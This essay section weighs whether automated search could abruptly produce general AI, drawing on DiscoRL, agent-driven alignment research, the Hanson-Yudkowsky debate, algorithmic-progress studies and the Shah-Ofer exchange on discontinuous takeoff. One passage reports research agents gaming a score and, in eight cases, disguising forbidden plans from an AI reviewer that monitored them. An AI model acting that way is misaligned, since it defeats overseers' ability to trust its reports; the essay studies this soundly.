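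The design held up in a model nearly nine times larger, with 1.3 billion weights. It beat all three human-designed rivals in every category, though modestly. Its common-sense score, for example, was 54.5 per cent, against 52.7 for the baseline. Unlike the ASI-Arch finalists, it needed almost no extra computation. People had set a speed requirement for it in advance, and had also fixed the network's depth and width, the training data and the method for adjusting the weights. The agents did what engineers would recognise as design work, but only on one component of a network whose general plan already existed.

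### A learning rule that nobody wrote

The result hardest to reconcile with Byrnes's position comes from Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, who reported in *Nature* that they had used an automated process to find the learning rule itself. Their system, DiscoRL, finds rules for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward, as the Pac-Man player does.

A human-written reinforcement learning rule specifies what the player should predict (usually how much reward is still to come) and how its weights should change when a prediction is wrong. In DiscoRL, the player makes extra predictions that nobody has assigned a meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes the player's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for the actions and predictions. The player then adjusts its weights to move closer to those targets.

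The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its targets are useless. A large population of players trains with it, each in its own game. The outer process repeatedly calculates which small change to the meta-network would have increased the players' rewards, and makes that change. Over time the targets improve, and researchers can then freeze the meta-network and use it to train new players from scratch.

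The resulting rule matched or beat the best human-written ones on several benchmarks, including games not used in the search. It also improved when Oh and colleagues used more games and more varied ones, which supports Clune's expectation that automated discovery can make use of extra computing power. According to Gaspard's *GREMLIN* (2026), the version trained on 103 games took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. That is a lot of computation, but far less than evolution used across the whole planet.

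People chose the games and, with them, the rewards. They also decided that the learning rule would work by setting targets, and they wrote the procedure for improving it. The search determined what the players predict and how they learn from those predictions, which the researchers could only investigate afterwards. They found that some of the predictions anticipate large rewards, or how varied the player's choices are about to become, but they cannot write the rule down as a few equations. I doubt Byrnes would call the search's contribution mere tuning.

 

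The released version of the discovered rule beat DQN, a human-designed algorithm from 2015, on only two of six games when Gaspard compared them using small networks and short training. These conditions were far from the ones the rule was trained for, so the test is better evidence of how widely the rule applies than of how good it can be.

Gaspard's own experiment moved closer to Clune's third pillar, the automatic generation of environments. He replaced the human-designed games with sixteen whose workings and rewards came from random neural networks, and trained a new rule on them for about 616 GPU-hours. Players using this rule did better than players using an untrained one on all 26 games he tried, including six made by people. DQN, an algorithm more than ten years old, still beat them on all but one of the games. A system can evidently learn something about how to learn from generated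 environments, although people designed the generator and screened its output.

Taken literally, Byrnes's claim that no learning algorithm came from automated search already had an exception when he made it. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had found an entire update rule by search, and it learned to play Atari games tolerably well after training only on toy problems. Byrnes did allow for exceptions, but added that, as far as he knew, none had led to state-of-the-art results. That was a fair description at the time. *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, from 2022, still described attempts to discover such rules with little built-in structure as unsuccessful. DiscoRL has since achieved state-of-the-art results with a discovered rule, so Byrnes's qualification no longer holds.

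His prediction about general AI has held up better. DiscoRL's rule trains systems to play games, and nothing in the results shows that it could train one to do most intellectual work. His point about cost also still applies at that scale, since a search that needs thousands of complete training runs is affordable for game-playing systems but ruinously expensive for the largest language models. No published search has yet produced a learner that is both general and poorly understood, as the first premise requires. DiscoRL found a poorly understood learner that is not general, while the architecture agents have improved parts of fairly general systems in ways people can follow.

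### Discovery works where success can be scored

All these searches had a score to climb. Two studies from August 2026, both involving Anthropic, show how much depends on that.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, a team of five agents read a survey of the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Each trial took about half an hour on one GPU, and a team could work for up to 48 hours.

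The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed, combined across several benchmarks as a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, closing half of each gap gives

$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5,$$

while closing one gap completely and leaving the other untouched gives zero. An agent therefore could not win by fixing one test and ignoring the rest. A method that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

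The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen, and methods chosen using that benchmark worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed something, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

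The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. It is still some evidence of where the agents' strength lies. When Chen and colleagues gave some agents a human idea to start from, those agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The agents also stuck closely to known methods, and 98 per cent of their proposals for sycophancy were variations on one published approach.

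In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the corrected model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is fairly close to the loop in which AI prepares its own successor, but only for failures that people had already identified and could measure.

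The other study tested whether models can recognise good research before anyone has done it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to rate research proposals and discuss their disagreements, then kept 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher and 50 per cent for guessing. Almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, even though both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

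With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Fable 5 also reached 69 per cent on pairs that addressed different research questions, so its difficulty may come partly from how it compares two answers to the same question. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a proper chance to judge the proposals, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each and the model did little reasoning and no web searches. The researchers' preferences are also only guesses about which projects would succeed.

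Other tests support the same conclusion, though. *TastyBench* found that leading models were bad at predicting which papers would quickly gather citations, although the paper itself questions whether this measure is reliable. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with the papers that researchers went on to write. Experts who did not know the source judged the AI proposals that differed from the field's later work less feasible than equally unusual human papers. This makes it less likely that those proposals were simply good ideas the field had overlooked.

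Together, the results suggest that agents can discover things without much judgement when trials are quick and success can be scored. Chen's agents could be wrong most of the time and still make progress, because 150 half-hour trials shared among five agents take only 15 hours. If each trial took a month, the same search would take two and a half years, and picking the right experiment in advance would matter a great deal. Many questions about the largest models require slow trials like these.

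Some questions have no reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated work on them could produce convincing results with systematic errors that both people and agents miss. This could make people falsely confident even if no agent intends harm. It supports Lermen's view that automation favours capability research, although the parts of alignment that people have turned into benchmarks seem to automate quite well.

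### What readable designs change about opacity

Clune's worry about one very large black box applies much more to DiscoRL than to the research agents. Anyone with the right training can read the design that Liu's agents produced, see why each part is there, and remove a part to find out what it does. If a research agent discovered an important new principle of learning, the discovery would probably come as code with an explanation, so a competent reader would have a chance of noticing it.

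That chance depends on someone reading it. Chen's agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than the researchers could check by rerunning them. Each agent therefore had to write a short paper describing its method before seeing any results. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the paper matched the code. This is sensible, but it means the researchers relied mostly on AI to find out what the agents had done.

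Explanations can also mislead. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. Most was crude, such as resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these came near the top of the rankings. However, the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and the researchers expect that more determined ones could cheat in worse ways.

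A new architecture may also make the trained weights harder to study, even for an engineer who understands every line of the design. Much of the research on how networks work internally concerns the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. *AI in 2025 gestalt*, a review of the year's research, warns that a switch to a different way of learning could make large parts of that work irrelevant, although some methods have proved surprisingly robust.

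Researchers can sometimes turn an opaque discovered rule into one that people can understand. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, researchers searched for one component of a learning rule, studied what the search had found, and used it to write a compact formula that performed as well as the leading methods. The result was much easier to interpret because they had confined the search to a family of rules that people already understood. DiscoRL's designers gave their search more freedom, and they present the flexibility of a neural network over simple equations as an advantage. If developers get better results from rules they cannot read, they will have little reason to return to readable ones.

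## Whether a few simple principles account for intelligence

No automated search has so far found a general learner. Perhaps nobody has searched well enough, or perhaps general intelligence doesn't come from any one thing that a search could find. If the latter is true, the argument's second premise is false.

### What there might be to find

"What matters for intelligence" could mean one simple learning principle, comparable to natural selection, which can be stated in a sentence (variation, inheritance, unequal survival) yet produced both orchids and whales. It could also mean a handful of ingredients, perhaps five or twenty, that a system needs together. Or there may be no core, only a long list of separate skills and tricks, much as an economy depends on thousands of trades rather than one method of production.

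If a single principle accounts for intelligence, the search for it has to succeed only once. Until then, more effort brings little visible progress, and recalcitrance looks very high. Once the principle is found, recalcitrance drops because the remaining work is mostly training. This drop could catch developers off guard.

If intelligence requires only a handful of ingredients, the difficulty of finding them depends largely on whether each one helps by itself. Suppose there are six, with ten candidate versions of each. If every correct choice improves the system a little, a search can settle them one at a time in 60 trials, and recalcitrance would fall in steps. If nothing works until all six are right, the search faces a million combinations, and recalcitrance would stay high until it finds the right one.

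Surprise is least likely if intelligence depends on a long list of tricks. No single run could find them all, each discovery would add a little, and a hard takeoff would require an enormous increase in effort.

Simplicity alone does not make something easy to find, though. A 1,000-bit program is no longer than a short sentence, but there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of that length. The premise therefore requires both a simple core and some way to tell whether a search is getting closer to it.

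### The brain as evidence for a simple core

Byrnes, who argued in 2021 that people would design general AI themselves, thinks there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's language models lack. His main evidence in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is the human brain.

The genome has to contain the brain's design, but it has only about three billion letters, while an adult brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. The genes cannot list the connections one by one, so they must encode a procedure for growing a brain that then learns. Byrnes thinks most of the learning happens in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. He thinks the cortex runs a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and learns to handle vision, language, movement and reasoning.

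He also points to how many different things people do with this one design. Evolution didn't prepare anybody for industrial design or rocketry, yet people took up both without a new kind of brain. Someone learning to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets noticeably better within hours, without a research project first. Economists tend to assume that people will have to adapt AI to each new industry, and many AI researchers expect AI systems to do the adapting. Byrnes expects that nobody will need to do it, because a system with the right core would learn the job itself.

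The brain proves that a general learner can exist and that its blueprint is compact, but it is much less clear how compact. The genome's three billion letters could encode many separate inventions, and a reader of the post suggested that there might be twenty, each hard to discover. The cortex's six layers, with their different cell types and wiring, don't look much like a single principle either. Byrnes himself says that nobody knows how the cortex works and that the dozens of existing theories disagree.

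### Thirty person-years or fewer

Based on this picture, Byrnes thinks that once AI of the new kind does anything impressive, very little further research will be needed to reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. He guesses this will take "maybe 0–30 person-years", whereas by his reading *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of fast AI progress, has it taking millions.

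If 1,000 researchers could divide the work perfectly, a million person-years of research would take them a thousand years, and thirty person-years would take eleven days. Real research does not divide that neatly, and Byrnes allows for anywhere from no time to two years between "seemingly irrelevant" AI and superintelligence. Two years is too long to count as a hard takeoff.

Byrnes expects recalcitrance, in Bostrom's sense, to be low across the whole stretch, so intelligence would rise quickly even if research effort stayed the same. Recursive self-improvement could shorten the final part, but he thinks it would hardly matter by then, because an AI good enough to transform AI research would owe that ability to a general competence that already made it formidable at everything else.

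The simple core doesn't by itself explain why the gap should be so small, and Byrnes gives further reasons. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like learner would get no such head start. It would be more like AlphaZero, which learned Go from scratch by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed most of its development to reach the level of a skilled player and little more to go far beyond it. By the time the new system could do intellectual work that language models can't, its developers would have solved most of the hard problems. People could then add more artificial neurons, run it faster and make copies. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers about how the brain does it.

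Byrnes also challenges anyone who expects a slower takeoff to explain what would keep the new system short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work while still letting it do impressive things. He cannot see what that would be.

### Greenblatt's case for a slower takeoff

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that challenge in a comment under the post. He thinks the need to improve efficiency would slow progress. The first version of a new paradigm might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take a good deal of research. Meanwhile, companies would run the inefficient version in the data centres they already own. Byrnes has in mind a superintelligence trained on roughly the hardware of a gaming graphics card. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before this is possible, somebody will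 use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

He also denies that a simple core would mean quick development. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, he says, yet getting from the core idea to the current models took years. The evidence from Go supports him more than it supports Byrnes on this point. Go programs took many years to advance through the range of human skill, and Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

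Developers could also combine the new method with imitation of human text to make it useful sooner and its improvement more gradual. Byrnes doubts that this would help. He thinks a built-in habit of repeating what one hears would get in the way of understanding, because a person who hears something puzzling says "huh?" and tries to work it out. Greenblatt replied that people learn a lot from what others say and do, whatever the process is called.

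Greenblatt is more convincing about early versions. Byrnes expects researchers to make the algorithm efficient while it still looks unimportant, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that could take a few weeks. That may be true of researchers with one graphics card, but a company with a large data centre and a promising method would have strong reason to use both at once. Greenblatt's objection does not rule out a fast takeoff, but it makes thirty person-years look like the low end of a very wide range.

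### Hanson and Yudkowsky on architecture and content

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the same question in 2008, before the deep-learning boom. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that keeps improving its own tools in private until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who wanted to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

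Yudkowsky thought that "about ten" insights, or even one or two, might separate the AI of the time from superhuman AI. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson agreed that this was the crux and asked how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. If they are big enough, one team could build an AI around the first, use that AI to find the second, and get far ahead of everyone else.

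Yudkowsky argued that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which suggests a common mechanism. Hanson thought overall brain chemistry might explain this correlation. Yudkowsky also argued that people reason badly in systematic ways, so a better design may be possible. Hanson thought many of these errors might be a trade-off for thinking quickly and with little effort. Yudkowsky also cited how far humans have surpassed chimpanzees, which Hanson attributed to culture.

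His own case rested on the history of innovation, where most of the value comes from many small improvements. Older AI researchers had told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Above all he stressed content, the accumulated knowledge a mind works with. Douglas Lenat had impressed him on this point. Lenat built Eurisko, an early self-improving program, and concluded from it that AI learned slowly because it knew so little. He then spent decades on Cyc, a database of common-sense facts entered by hand.

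Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson foresaw the AI that followed their debate. The blog post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) scored their predictions. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc would fail. He was badly wrong about hardware, having guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. Hanson expected progress to come from using old methods with far more computing power, which describes the following decade quite well.

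The dispute over content is harder to settle. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned Go without human knowledge of the game and played better than earlier versions that had used it. Language models, however, learn from a large part of everything people have written, and nobody has built anything comparably general without that. This seems to support Hanson, but some readers of the retrospective objected that his view had implied a lot of custom engineering for each skill. One network that learns law, chemistry and programming from the same text is hard to reconcile with that.

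I think Yudkowsky and Hanson were partly describing different things. Yudkowsky's claim fits the outer algorithm, which in a language model is short enough to teach in a course, while Hanson's fits the inner algorithm, whose abilities come from trillions of words of other people's work. A search might therefore find the principle and still produce only a learner that hasn't learned anything yet. The danger would depend largely on how fast that learner could acquire knowledge.

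### Where the gains in language models came from

The history of language models offers a way to test whether progress comes mostly from a few large advances. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions produced this reduction.

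They first removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Going from the older architecture to a Transformer with all the tested improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate estimates gives 21.7.

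Comparisons at different scales, however, showed that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computing power. Many language models before the Transformer were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and carry a running memory forward. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

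Until 2022, many developers may have followed a formula that made networks too large for the amount of text they trained on. Like the previous change, the correction, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it, made little difference to small models and a substantial one to large ones. Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Reduction in computation | Share of the total gain |
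| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The Transformer's share, for example, is

$$\frac{\log 352}{\log 3360} \approx 0.72.$$

Two changes thus account for 88 per cent of the estimated gain. However, the estimate relies on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and small errors in the trend would grow a great deal when extended to the models of 2023. The total is also about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and many small inventions or better training data might explain the difference.

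Byrnes reached a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), relying partly on this study. He guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the Transformer itself, add up to less than a factor of ten. As a rough check, he looked at nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8 from better data.

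Better data may be the largest source of progress since the Transformer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired public training recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from different years. In their small models, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Every recipe they used already had a Transformer, so this fits with Gundlach's result. Much of the improvement came from better filtering of roughly the same web pages. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had argued for the same ranking, although he saw signs that new architectures and training methods were starting to matter more.

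All these figures leave out a lot. Patel and Han point out that much of the work on architectures was meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't show up as a saving in small runs. Many of the gains since 2024 have come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected to Byrnes setting this aside, because it lets a small model do what a much larger one couldn't. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which includes such methods, estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, far more than the usual estimate of about three.

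A few large innovations account for most of the measurable gains from architecture. Hanson told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that he would be interested in examples of big, lumpy innovations in AI, and the Transformer looks like one. But it didn't produce anything like the takeoff Yudkowsky had in mind, because its advantage grew only as people bought more chips and collected more text over many years.

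Byrnes takes the history as mild support for a sudden takeoff. If researchers quickly get close to the best that a given approach can do, a long series of small improvements will not slow the next approach down. He admits that the analogy is weak and that he has no experience training language models. The history also supports his view only if the next approach needs little data and computing power, as he expects. If it needs a great deal of both, as the Transformer does, the same history suggests a slower takeoff.

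### What scale means for a search

If the value of an idea depends on scale, people can't treat better algorithms as a substitute for hardware. Forecasters often write

$$C = A \times T,$$

where *C* is capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing power used in training. In that formula, a tenfold better algorithm is worth as much as ten times the hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to exploit them. Automated researchers could then make a brilliant discovery and have to wait for the chips that would make it pay.

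Scale also affects whether a search finds the idea at all. Experiments on small models would probably have picked out the Transformer, which was already well ahead at that size, but could easily have missed Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some valuable algorithms might even do worse than their rivals at small sizes. ASI-Arch screened nearly 1,800 designs on very small networks, so it would have discarded such an algorithm, even if it reflected a simple principle of intelligence.

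Data work, by contrast, consists of many choices that an agent can test by training a model and checking the score. Patel and Han credit Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could therefore speed it up. So automation might bring fast progress even if Hanson is right that intelligence has no simple core, although developers would then have a better chance of anticipating it.

### Language models and the Riemann hypothesis

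Byrnes's forecast depends on language models falling short of superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* he wrote that they would not reach it, "not soon, not ever", though he added that he could be wrong and did not argue the point there. He believes nearly all their power comes from imitating people, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. He expected them to remain helpful tools for researchers, like a good programming environment, and never to become autonomous researchers.

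In the same post, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, to answer the common objection that if a far better kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it by now. He replied that nobody had proved the hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and that its proof might still turn out to be elegant.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had improved a long-standing related result. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), an employee told Claude to believe in itself, and it then coordinated about 60 subagents over a day and a half. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis "no closer to being solved". On 20 November, Anthropic's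 mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The day after its release, following several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

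Byrnes's analogy still holds after the proof. The problem went unsolved for 167 years even though many brilliant people wanted to solve it, so an important idea about learning could have gone unnoticed too. But the proof undermines his view of language models. They have now gone beyond existing human knowledge on one of the most famous questions in mathematics, so it no longer seems reasonable to call Claude a tool in the same class as a programming environment.

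His broader claim is harder to refute. Success is much easier to score in mathematics than in most of life, and leading models did little better than chance when Baig's team asked them to choose between research proposals. Byrnes's test was whether an AI could found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, and there is no public report of one doing so. Still, he offered no evidence for "not ever", and one year is far too short to confirm a forecast that strong.

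If language models reach superintelligence, Byrnes's reason for expecting a sharp takeoff disappears, because no new paradigm would have to arrive in an unprepared world. If they stop short but keep improving as researchers, they might be the ones to find the simple core. Byrnes considered this possibility and said he wasn't sure he cared, since his concern was with what happens afterwards. But it matters a great deal for speed. Thirty person-years is about one day's work for 10,000 agents that each match a human researcher, if they divide it perfectly. In practice the work would take longer, both because they couldn't divide it perfectly and because of training runs, which Byrnes guesses would take a couple of weeks each. Even so, the low recalcitrance he expects would then coincide with the very large research effort that others expect from automation, and the takeoff could be faster than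 with either alone.

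## Whether a search would pass through weaker systems first

Developers would have some warning of even a very fast takeoff if their searches had already produced nearly general systems. The argument's third premise is that they might not get this warning, because a search could go straight from unimpressive systems to a general learner, though Clune claims only that this is possible.

Much of the optimism about AI depends on discontinuous progress being unlikely. Rohin Shah, the safety researcher who reviewed Clune's paper, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at roughly 10 per cent if people who worry about the long-term future did nothing extra to prevent it. He put it at 70 per cent if progress turned out to be discontinuous, though he was far less sure of that number.

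### A billion dollars on one search

Shah gave these estimates in issue 80 of his *Alignment Newsletter*. In the comments, he asked how anyone could stumble on the principles of intelligence by trial and error. A commenter called Ofer replied with a scenario in which a leading laboratory spends a billion dollars on a single neural architecture search, over a slightly new range of network layouts. The search comes across a complicated layout that, after an expensive training run, turns out to be a general intelligence.

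Shah thought a jump like this would require *fragility*, meaning that even a slight change to the working design breaks it. But a search that improves designs in small steps could only find a fragile design by happening to start at it, because the neighbouring designs are all useless and give the search no improvements to follow.

Ofer didn't think fragility was necessary for a surprise. A single run might progress gradually from poor designs to almost general ones and then to a general one, which would still be a shock if no *earlier* run had come close. Earlier runs might have fallen short because they were smaller or because they took a different path through the possible designs. Two searches of the same range of designs can end with very different designs merely because they used different random numbers.

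Shah then asked why the earlier runs would have been so much worse, and argued that people who work by trial and error do not go from a $1 million search to a $1 billion one without trying $10 million first. Ofer accepted this and was willing to assume a $100 million search just before the $1 billion one. Shah was confident that the $100 million search would produce something almost general, but Ofer had no firm view on this.

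Ofer also distrusted forecasts from past trends, since anyone extrapolating from the years before 2011 would have missed the deep-learning boom. In reply, Shah attributed the change in 2012 to people using more computing power for neural networks. A forecast based on computing power rather than time would probably have done fairly well.

Language models have so far developed much as Shah would have predicted. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and today's models, developers built a long series of larger and better ones. But this progress came from ordinary training, where people expected bigger models to be better, so it is weaker evidence about a search over unfamiliar designs.

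### What ten times the budget buys

Compared with the $100 million search, the billion-dollar search could try up to ten times as many designs, or designs up to ten times as large. Shah saw nothing in machine-learning practice to suggest that a tenfold increase in size would turn a system nowhere near general intelligence into a general one. For the number of designs, he used a simple model in which the search picks at random and each design has a score drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The expected best of *n* designs is then

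$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

so going from 100 designs to 1,000 raises it from 0.990 to 0.999. The smaller search has already found almost everything there is to gain.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that scores are spread evenly, which caps how good a design can be and puts one design in a hundred within 0.01 of the cap. Good designs are surely rarer than that, as Shah acknowledged when he called the real distribution more "bottom-heavy". If instead every design scores at least 1 and the share scoring above *x* is 1/*x*² (a Pareto distribution with exponent 2), most designs are poor and a few are enormously better. The expected best score is then roughly √(π*n*).

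| Designs tried | Expected best, even scores | Expected best, heavy-tailed scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.909 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 56.1 |

With heavy-tailed scores, searching ten times as many designs roughly triples the best result. This gain is large but predictable on average, so a laboratory whose best score tripled between 10 designs and 100 would expect it to triple again at 1,000. Surprises would come mainly from luck, with about a 3 per cent chance that the 1,000-design search finds a design more than ten times as good as the expected best of the 100-design search.

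Both models also equate a system's score with its ability. If a system has to score 50 before it can do any research, an ordinary tripling from 18 to 56 would look like a jump to anyone who looked only at research ability.

Ofer objected that general designs might be extremely rare, perhaps one in ten billion, even if none of them is fragile. Shah answered that almost general designs would then be more common, say one in a billion, and that a search would therefore be likely to find one of those first. If they are ten times as common, the chance that a random search meets a general design before an almost general one is

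$$\frac{1}{1+10} \approx 0.09,$$

or 1 in 11. He expected the real ratio to be much larger. With a thousand settings and ten options for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible designs, and he thought the almost general ones would outnumber the general ones by several orders of magnitude. At 1,000 to one, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent.

Finding an almost general design gives little warning if a general one turns up an hour later in the same run, so a useful warning has to come from an earlier, smaller search. Suppose the larger search tries ten billion designs, enough to find one general design on average, and the smaller search tries one billion. If almost general designs are ten times as common as general ones, the smaller search has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they are a hundred times as common, it is nearly certain to find one.

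Shah's argument is therefore strong if almost general designs are hundreds of times as common as general ones, but only moderately reassuring if they are ten times as common. Nobody has measured the ratio, and it depends partly on what people count as almost general. The quantities are also far from realistic for random search, since ASI-Arch, the 2025 architecture system, ran fewer than 2,000 experiments.

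### Searches that take small steps

A search that tries so few designs has to use the results from each one to choose the next. Ofer pointed out that real architecture searches use evolution or reinforcement learning rather than drawing designs at random. They usually move from a good design to similar ones, so what they find depends on where they start. Designs that are almost general could be fairly common and still give no warning if earlier searches never reached them.

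Suppose one starting point in ten lies on a slope leading up to general intelligence, and the other nine lie on slopes that end at mediocre designs. A laboratory that makes nine runs from random starting points has a 39 per cent chance (0.9⁹) of seeing only mediocre results. The tenth run might then climb through the almost general designs to a general one in a few weeks. In this example, no design is fragile and every run has the same budget.

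Shah replied that an almost general design would require slightly less of whatever let the billion-dollar search reach a general one, and that the $100 million search would have had that much. This argument is convincing when the runs differ only in budget, but it doesn't work when they differ in luck, as in the example, or when the big run explores a kind of design nobody has tried before. Many small runs from varied starting points would help with luck, and trying a new kind of design on a small budget first would help with novelty.

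*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* (niplav, 2020) uses a small simulation to show how the shape of a landscape can cause jumps in an AI's intelligence. Each point on the artificial landscape represents an algorithm, and the point's height represents that algorithm's intelligence. At every step, the AI moves to a better neighbouring point if there is one, then searches the region around it and moves to the highest point it finds. The region grows with the AI's intelligence, and the AI's resources grow by 0.1 per cent a step.

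An AI on a low peak can stay there for a long time while its resources slowly build up. Eventually the region it can search becomes wide enough to include a higher peak across the valley, and the AI moves there in a single step. From the new peak it can search even further. Nine of the 14 runs had at least one jump after the first step, and one jump made the AI about 16 times as intelligent.

This result is suggestive at best. niplav generated the landscapes with a method for drawing realistic mountains. Nearby points on them have similar heights and almost none are at zero, whereas most real algorithms have no intelligence. The largest landscape had only 43 million points, and each setting got a single run. niplav labels confidence in the model "highly unlikely". The simulated AI searches for its own replacement, so the simulation models self-improvement rather than Ofer's search, in which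 the outer algorithm stays the same. The simulation does show that a steady increase in resources can produce sudden gains even without fragile designs, if valleys separate the good designs.

### Mediocre self-improvers before great ones

Paul Christiano's argument against jumps in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) applies to any kind of search. In most fields, he argued, it is easier to work out how to do something slightly worse than how to do it well, so if many people want the result, somebody will produce the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would itself transform the world, so the extremely intelligent version would arrive in a world that had already changed a great deal.

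The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. Before an AI can redesign itself brilliantly, there should be AIs that do it slowly and badly, and developers would use them because even mediocre help with research is valuable. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano suggested measuring how well AI can make further AI progress without human input, and predicted that this ability would improve continuously. He expects that when AI takes over the work from people, progress will at first continue at about the same pace, then keep speeding up without a sudden jump at the handover.

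The gradual takeoff Christiano predicts would still be rapid by ordinary standards. He expects world output to double over some four-year period, which has never happened, before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's account of the debate, reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

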